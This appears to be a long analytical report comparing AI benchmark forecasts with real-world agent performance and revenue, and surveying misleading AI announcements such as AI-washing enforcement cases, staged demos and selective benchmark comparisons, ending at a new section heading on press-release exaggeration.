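McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, though the effect could have grown at companies that already saw one. The answers are managers' own estimates, and METR's trial showed how wrong people can be about AI's effect on their work. McKinsey advises companies on using AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits.

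### Naam's case against the benchmark forecasts

The evidence so far compares models' test results with what customers achieved with them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the tests themselves exaggerate what models can do in real work. He compared benchmark-based forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, AI could do research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person about 16 minutes, and tasks at Google that would take about nine minutes.

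Benchmark trends suggested tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41 times as long at Google (about six hours). The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high by the same comparison, but these figures measure different things.

| Measure | Which tasks | What the length means |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A fixed set, mostly software and research problems | Time a generally skilled person needs |
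| Estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index | None directly; it converts a model's combined benchmark score into a time horizon | The same as METR's, if the past relationship still holds |
| OpenAI's and Google's internal figures | Requests that employees actually gave to AI agents | Estimated time the work would take a person |

Part of the gap comes from differences in how fast people work. Naam notes that an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times, so a task that METR rates at two hours might take a specialist at OpenAI only 12 minutes. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave the forecasts about three times too high at OpenAI and four times too high at Google. If horizons double every four months, roughly their recent pace on METR's benchmark, the remaining gaps amount to a delay of seven or eight months.

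That conclusion depends on real-work horizons growing as fast as benchmark ones, but Naam argues that real-work horizons grew far more slowly between June and October. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own in March and October, and these success rates complicate the picture. The last two rows below are rough estimates from those shares, assuming that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length.

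| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The length of task that models could complete with 50% success more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but the length they could complete with 80% success barely changed. Naam's criticism is therefore much stronger for work that has to be reliable than for work where a person can discard the failures. The 80% estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but they are close to Naam's own figure.

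Task length may also be the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. If the kind of work matters that much, agents could fail at many short tasks and still complete some very long ones.

OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents a different mix of work as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The success rates would understate the models' improvement if staff gave agents harder work, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

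### How METR and the AI Futures Project see the gap

METR made some of Naam's points before he did. In January, METR (2026) warned that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software or mathematics. It added that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. Scores on these tasks are likely to rise quickly, even if many other kinds of work hardly change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result.

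On 20 November, the day Naam published his argument, METR released new measurements that included longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Some abilities still improved exponentially, mainly where a computer could check the answers.

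The AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines ten days earlier. Lifland and colleagues mainly cited METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This only partly answers Naam because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the estimate covers the kinds of task that are easy to measure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

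The AI Futures Project's forecast could still be right despite Naam's figures, because AI could double the speed of research while people still choose the experiments and correct the mistakes. His figures matter more to the project's prediction that AI will replace all of a company's researchers in 2027, because nobody would be left to correct the mistakes.

Epoch AI reached a similar result to Naam's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the organisation's staff. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees.

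### An unreliable agent can still be worth using

A model that fails more than half the time can save a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose an agent attempts a three-hour task and succeeds 46% of the time. On average it saves 83 minutes (0.46 × 180), minus the time someone spends checking its work. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person gains about an hour. If it takes 90 minutes, the person loses about 7 minutes. A small reduction in checking time can therefore make an agent worth using, even if its success rate stays the same.

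This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that can reliably do only very short tasks. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% from September. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team. Staff didn't pay for the agents themselves and the choice was hypothetical, but their answers strongly suggest that they find AI useful.

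However, OpenAI has unusually good conditions for using AI because its researchers know the models well and many of their results are easy to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that even there, work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

### Sales grew faster than almost anyone expected

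Patel's claim is much weaker if usefulness means what customers pay for. Annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12 or a similar estimate, has grown enormously at the two leading companies.

| Company and date | Annualised revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
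| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Almost $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

None of these figures is audited. The first two come from Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, and the third from The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. The fourth comes from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and the fifth from Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. OpenAI's reported figure rose from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks, so quickly that the two reports may have counted revenue differently.

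Even the more cautious revenue figures exceeded the forecasts. Enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected the industry's 2025 revenue to be about half of what it was, and the September 2026 revenue that *AI 2027* projects for its leading company is well below Anthropic's.

Anthropic also grew faster than it had planned. Dario Amodei said its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026). The company had planned for tenfold growth a year. At the rate Amodei gave, revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months, whereas the planned rate would have multiplied them by about 1.8. His figure covers one very good quarter, and Anthropic was a few months away from selling shares to the public.

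Patel expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The latest reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic already total about $135 billion. He also estimated that human office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and wrote that AI companies' revenue was 10,000 times too small for models as capable as those workers. But the leading companies' annualised revenue was about $30 billion at the end of 2025, so the gap was closer to 1,000 times. It has shrunk several-fold since then but is still very large.

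Rapid growth in the past doesn't guarantee more of it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus compares predicting that Anthropic will earn $2 trillion in 2030 to expecting a fast-growing baby to weigh a trillion pounds one day. His warning applies to forecasts of future revenue, not to the sales that surprised forecasters in 2025 and 2026, which have already happened if the reports are accurate.

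### Revenue can triple while most firms change little

AI sales can grow quickly while adoption grows slowly, because a few customers can account for most of the spending. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 18 use AI. Sixteen of them pay $10,000 a year each, and two software companies pay $1 million each, for a total of $2.16 million. Eight months later, 22 firms use AI. Twenty pay $10,000 a year each, and the same two software companies now pay $3 million each, for a total of $6.2 million. Revenue has almost tripled, but adoption has risen by only four percentage points, and 16 of the original 18 customers spend no more than before.

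The numbers above are invented, but AI use among OpenAI's staff is similarly concentrated. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day, almost ten times as much as the median researcher. Use at the 90th percentile had also grown faster, by 105% in a month compared with 62% at the median.

Household subscriptions add to AI revenue but not to the Census Bureau's count of firms using AI. Companies may also pay for AI long before they know whether it was worth buying, so revenue reflects both the gains buyers expect and those they have already made.

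The writer Richard Hanania thinks AI is a normal technology that will change the economy gradually. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he says people with this view prefer market indicators, and he uses Naam's graph to answer a critic who relied on benchmarks. But revenue, which is a market indicator, has grown even faster than optimists predicted. The indicators that support him are economic growth and employment, on which AI has had little visible effect.

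### Slow customers or inadequate models?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four stages that move at different speeds: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, a firm's decision to adopt a product, and its spread through society. Inventors can improve a model within months, but firms have to change jobs, training and working habits before they gain much from it, and governments may have to change laws.

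Electricity, for example, took decades to bring factories large gains. Owners gained little at first by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rearranged their buildings and production lines around many small motors and trained their workers differently. They would have needed to make these changes even with a better motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in areas where mistakes can hurt people. They describe a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to test such a product for a long time before relying on it, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

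Patel agrees that AI isn't yet widely useful outside programming, but he calls blaming slow diffusion a "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He thinks firms are slow to adopt AI because the models aren't good enough. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled, experienced immigrants join an economy immediately, without waiting decades for firms to reorganise. Patel argues that an AI with the same abilities should fit in even more easily, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and an employer who liked one copy could start another without worrying about a bad hire. If such an AI existed, he expects firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

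Patel thinks the main ability today's models lack is learning on the job. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a standard problem and it would be easy to train a model for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a worker has hundreds of small tasks like this. A human employee learns them from a few corrections, while a developer would need to build a separate training process for each.

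Patel (2025) became more cautious after trying to use AI himself. He had spent perhaps over 100 hours building small tools for his podcast to do jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at these short, simple language tasks. Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter, makes a similar point about emails. Most take less than an hour to write, well within the measured time horizon, yet billions of people still write their own. The newsletter acknowledges that some people underuse AI but puts more weight on what models can't do.

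The argument about immigrants is weaker than it looks, because even an able foreign doctor or lawyer often has to wait for a visa and a licence. An immigrant also takes a job already designed for a person. An AI that worked 50 times as fast would create new problems for the people who check its work, share its information and are responsible for its mistakes. Still, Patel's argument is the best reply to the idea that AI must spread as slowly as electricity, because an AI that could reorganise a firm's work would remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

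The figures from inside AI companies support Patel on today's models. At OpenAI, agents failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, even though its researchers are enthusiastic, have plenty of computing power and don't need to persuade a cautious purchasing department. This suggests that slow customers aren't the whole problem.

Evidence from programming partly supports each side. Once coding agents improved, programmers adopted them so quickly that METR struggled to recruit people willing to work without them, as Patel would expect of a good enough tool. But their organisations must still review, test and sell what they write, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than coding activity, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better.

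Someone forecasting AI's effect on a profession therefore needs one date for when workers will use the tools and a later one for when their organisations will produce much more. Better models could bring both dates forward, but the second also depends on work that the model doesn't do. Patel has changed his own timelines since December 2025, and Zvi lists him among the people who moved theirs earlier after METR's report on Anthropic.

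## When is an AI announcement misleading?

A company that promises a product for June and ships it in September has made a bad forecast, but most companies that do this aren't being dishonest. To deceive people, a company has to know that what it tells them is untrue, or intend them to draw a conclusion it knows is wrong. A missed date doesn't show either of these. Emails, testimony and what the staff were doing when the company made the claim are better evidence.

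| Kind of announcement | Why it misleads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The product doesn't do what the company says it does | Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto |
| Staged or edited demonstration | Viewers can't tell how much the staff arranged, cut or controlled | Tesla's 2016 video, Google's Gemini video |
| True result measured selectively | The number is right, but the conditions or the comparison flatter the product | GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 |
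| Product advertised before it works | Customers buy something that can't yet do what the advertisement shows | Apple's Siri |

### False statements about using AI

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced settled charges against two investment advisers. Delphia had advertised that it trained an AI on its clients' data to pick companies that were about to do well. According to the SEC's order, Delphia admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had never used the data this way or built such a program, but it kept making similar claims. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

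Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's charges, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024) reports that Global Predictions said it had clarified its marketing.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. At first, all the speech recognition technology belonged to another company, and Presto didn't disclose this. Presto later built its own technology. According to SEC figures reported in Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025), the original version of that technology needed a person to step in on every order, and with a more advanced pilot version, a person entered about 70% of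 orders between June and December 2023.

Presto also reported that about 95% of orders needed no human intervention. The SEC found that Presto's figure for its own technology included only help from restaurant staff and left out workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India. If 1,000 customers had ordered through the pilot version, restaurant staff might have helped with 50 orders while remote workers typed in about 700, so the software would have handled at most 300 without a person.

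Presto disclosed the 70% figure in filings in late 2023. That August, the company had claimed that Presto Voice took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. Presto's next chief executive, Lefevre, said the workers kept the AI from learning from unusual orders by stepping in too often. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, he describes a trial without them. Presto warned restaurants that results would probably be worse at first.

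In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the rules but didn't fine it. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that the SEC cited the company's poor finances and its cooperation. The lack of a fine therefore doesn't mean the SEC thought the false claims were minor.

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, was criminally charged with fraud. He told investors that AI completed purchases from any online shop after a single tap. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that call-centre workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, according to Internet Retailing's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. The technology news site The Information had reported on the manual work in 2022, three years before the charges.

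Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly because of these claims, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors also allege that before the 2021 holiday season he had engineers build simple bots to make some purchases, after telling people that Nate didn't use bots. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty in December 2025. The SEC's cases ended in findings, but prosecutors would still have to prove these charges.

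They would also have to prove that Saniger meant to deceive. The SEC didn't need to establish intent in its settlement with Delphia, because an investment adviser can break the rules it applied there through carelessness alone. Delphia still seems to have known its claims were false, since it kept advertising the program after telling examiners that it didn't exist. Presto would also find it hard to claim it didn't know. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the SEC relied on Presto itself having hired, trained and supervised the people taking the orders.

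### Staged and edited demonstrations

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving through California streets and parking itself. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". Elon Musk promoted it as a drive with no human input. Tesla had just started selling a "full self-driving" option, so the video helped sell a product that didn't exist yet.

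Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a fuller account of the video under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. The car had followed a route that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, which customers' cars couldn't do. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to film it parking itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what was available to customers.

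Musk had given staff a similar explanation before filming, in an email that Bloomberg published. He wrote that they could hard-code parts of the drive and that he would tell the world this was what the car "will" be able to do. The email suggests that he expected the technology to catch up, though he knew Tesla had prepared the demonstration specially. But the caption was in the present tense, and viewers could not have known about the mapped route or the failed runs.

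Google released its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. In the video, a person draws a duck, moves cups around and plays rock, paper, scissors, while Gemini seems to watch and chat aloud in real time. Bloomberg's Parmy Olson reported the next day that Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In a note under the video, Google admitted that it had shortened the answers and cut the delays, but it didn't mention the stills or the typing.

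Some prompts also included more help than the video showed. For rock, paper, scissors, Google showed the model pictures of all three hand positions together and added a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed this in a blog post for developers about how it made the video. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied to critics that all the prompts and answers were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what people could build with Gemini.

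The developers' post is good evidence that Google wasn't trying to keep its method secret. But far more people would have watched the video than read the post, and Google chose to make the video look like a live conversation. The video turned out to be a fairly good forecast. In spring 2025, about 16 months later, Google gave phone users a version of Gemini that could talk with them about live video from their camera. But a viewer who thought Gemini could already do this in 2023 was wrong about the capability as well as the release date.

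Cognition, a start-up, introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin taking a job from Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. A month later the programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the original job. The customer had wanted instructions for running an image-recognition model on a rented server, but Devin didn't produce them. Brown also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written. He did the work in about 36 minutes, while the timestamps on Devin's screen showed it taking more than six hours.

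Brown accepted that Devin was impressive in some ways, but he objected to what Cognition had said and left out. Cognition had also published a test result that should have tempered expectations. Devin fixed 13.86% of the real software problems in a sample from the SWE-bench benchmark, which was a record at the time but still meant failing on about six problems out of seven. The video showed a single successful job, which gave viewers a very different idea of Devin's reliability.

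Robot demonstrations can mislead when they don't make clear whether a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture making the same movements. Musk then added that Optimus couldn't yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event. Bloomberg reported that staff were remotely controlling many of these interactions, although AI handled the walking. When a guest asked, the voice coming from a robot bartender said that a human was assisting it.

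The robot maker 1X told buyers when it started taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, in October 2025 that a remote operator could take over for chores Neo hadn't learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, an operator controlled everything she saw it do, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. Remote control isn't deceptive if buyers know about it, but a remotely controlled demonstration is evidence about the robot's body and not its intelligence.

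### OpenAI's 99.9%

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that its scores no longer distinguish between them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, and its score compares how efficiently models and people solve them. ARC Prize, the non-profit that created the benchmark, ran the games itself and got scores of both 99.9% and 62.7%.

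The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls what the model sees and remembers. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model must choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

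| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

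ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, so the comparison is fair. It also thinks a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT lets them do so.

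Both arguments are reasonable, because the Standard harness is better for comparing models and OpenAI's settings are better for predicting what its customers will get. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what it can do with good software around it.

The comparison in OpenAI's launch post is harder to defend. Its table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two lower scores came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra, but didn't say that the other models were tested without this advantage. The technology site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison.

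In July, OpenAI had found that its settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. If the same ratio applied to the private games, Sol would have scored about 22% instead of 7.8%. Astra's lead over Sol was therefore probably about 78 points with OpenAI's settings, or 55 points in the Standard harness, but the table showed 92. Astra was far better than Sol by any of these figures, but the table exaggerated the gap. The table was also unfair to Anthropic, because TNW reports that Nvidia has since built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 clears every level.

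The July experiment helps to show what OpenAI knew. The company had argued for these settings five weeks before the launch, so it didn't invent the argument to excuse a disappointing score. But it also knew that the settings could nearly triple a result, so it is hard to believe that nobody noticed the problem with the table.

Google's comparison for Gemini Ultra in December 2023 was more misleading. Google compared the model's 90.0% on the MMLU exam questions with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from a method that samples 32 lines of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4's came from a simpler test with five worked examples. On that simpler test, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Google's technical report gave all of these figures, but the choice of headline figures changed which model seemed to be ahead, whereas Astra leads on ARC-AGI-3 either way.

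OpenAI also changed five figures after publishing its post, according to a *Fortune* investigation that TNW describes. It lowered one of Astra's error rates from 4.2% to 2% and then raised it again, and it cut a mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% before settling on 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call re-running tests until the numbers improve "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that companies are often still changing the model and the grading in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits also helped Anthropic, so they seem more likely to result from haste than from a plan, but OpenAI should have told readers what it had changed.

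Some launch coverage treated the score as a sign that human-level AI had arrived. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Unlike most human work, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals that a player can discover.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Selective accounts can also affect who gets credit for a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had "autonomously discovered" the system, which the company named ART. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. ART occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. Nobody knows yet what ART does.

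About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for about 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. Anthropic said people's role was to give the initial instructions and do the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Days later, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), republished from *The New York Times*. His group says it had studied the system for four years.

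Who found the system first and whether Claude found it independently are separate questions. If the Copenhagen group hadn't published its results, Anthropic's staff couldn't have found them in the scientific literature, and could have honestly but wrongly believed that Claude was first. Whether Claude worked independently depends on whether anything from the group's conversations reached the model that did the search, for example through training.

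Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), offers some evidence that the agent worked independently. It traces the discovery to an agent that read the DNA directly and noticed the unusual repeats. The company's scientists also gave the same sequences to seven Anthropic models. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). One model's rate fell to 32% when the DNA was in files and the model had analysis tools.

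So Claude didn't need inside knowledge to see the repeats once it had the right DNA. The test doesn't show why the agents chose this family from more than 200,000 genes, which is the step where a hint from earlier conversations would have helped most. A Stanford team published its discovery of similar repeats beside another enzyme family the same week, which makes an independent find more plausible. None of this shows whether the Copenhagen group's work reached Claude.

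The word "discovered" is also broad. Other scientists had published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but they hadn't described the repeats or the partner gene. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was already known. The headline's "helped discover" is a safer description than Anthropic's own while the dispute continues.

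### Apple advertised a Siri that nobody could use

Apple's presentation of its new Siri in June 2024 was an ordinary preannouncement, and products announced this way often ship late for honest reasons. In one example from the presentation, a woman asked Siri when her mother's flight would land.

In September, Apple launched the iPhone 16 and marketed it as built for the company's new AI features. In one television advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man she met at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it. No iPhone on sale at the time could do that. Apple withdrew the advertisement in March 2025, when it announced that the feature would be delayed.

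Buyers sued within two weeks, alleging that Apple had sold them phones by advertising features that didn't exist. In April the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews American advertisements, criticised Apple for presenting its AI features as "available now" when some weren't. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations. Shareholders brought a separate case in June over what Apple had told them about its progress.

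Apple's executives denied faking the original presentation. Craig Federighi, the software chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Apple had filmed real working software. If so, the June presentation showed a real capability and the release forecast was simply wrong. This defence doesn't cover the advertisement, because even if Apple didn't know the features would be late, it knew that a customer who bought the phone that day couldn't use them.

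The features still weren't out in January 2026, 19 months after the presentation. The lawsuits are about whether the advertising misled people who have already bought phones, so a later release wouldn't settle them.

### Four questions to ask about an announcement

Knowing who ran the test helps readers judge whether an announcement is misleading. Google and Cognition filmed their own products, while ARC Prize tested Astra and published every score. An outside tester makes a false score much less likely, but can't stop a company from using an accurate score in an unfair comparison.

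Viewers can learn little from a single success unless they know how many attempts were made. Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly one time in five. If its makers film ten attempts, they have an 89% chance of getting at least one good video (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That video could look the same as one of a robot that succeeds every time. Tesla's test drivers had to take over on some runs, but its video showed only the drive the company selected.

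Companies should also say whether a human helped, and what they count as help. Presto's 95% figure sounded like a measure of automation because most people would count a worker in Manila typing in the order as human intervention. A useful figure would be the human working time per order, wherever the worker was.

Finally, it matters who can use the product today, because outsiders can test a product themselves once it is on sale, which a video doesn't allow. Cognition began selling Devin to any team for $500 a month in December 2024, nine months after the demonstrations. Researchers at the AI laboratory Answer.AI then gave it 20 tasks of their own. It completed three, failed at 14 and had inconclusive results on the other three.

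## Do company announcements change what people expect?

In the best-documented AI case, an announcement changed forecasts. OpenAI published high test scores for its o3 model in December 2024, and forecasts of the following year's scores rose sharply within weeks. The version released to customers four months later scored much lower. But forecasters had mostly expected far too little progress before the announcement, so their revised forecasts were more accurate.

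Few forecasters test a new model before forming an opinion of it. Most rely on the company's post, a news story or another forecaster's reaction. The evidence about how these sources affect expectations varies a lot in quality.

| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to news | A randomised trial and several observational studies, all about health research | Fairly good for health, indirect for AI |
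| Announcement to investors and the public | Share prices after AI launches | Weak, because many things move share prices at once |
| Announcement to published forecasts | A survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3 | Moderate: a large change, but probably in different people |

### From press release to news story

Researchers have studied the first step most carefully in health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the research paper it described and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the research paper did.

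| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures show that exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news are correlated, but not that one causes the other. A press officer and a journalist might independently turn a paper about a drug that shrinks tumours in mice into a story about curing people. Sumner and colleagues think journalists rely heavily on press releases, which makes copying the more likely explanation.

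Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Of those that overstated a cause, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and chance could explain the difference. Press offices may also have learned from the study. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of press releases that overstated a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, though other things could explain the fall.

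*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested cause and effect directly by randomly assigning changes to press releases. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication. For some, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For others, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could prove a cause. Some releases got both changes, and a control group got a trivial one, such as "drink" instead of "beverage".

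The effect was small. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested new claims and 52% when they hadn't. That gain came from the releases that got both changes. The main claims in the stories didn't clearly improve.

However, the trial barely changed the press releases. Press offices could reject the researchers' suggestions, and many were already writing more carefully. With the suggestions, 76% of press release headlines matched the evidence, compared with 70% without them, a difference too small to have much effect on the news.

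Adams and colleagues then ignored the random groups and compared the press releases as published. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release headline did, and 32% when it didn't. This comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study. Their result for warnings is more convincing. About 20% of news stories explained whether the research could prove a cause when the press release did, but under 1% did when it didn't, so journalists probably took the explanation from the press release.

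### Would the same thing happen with AI?

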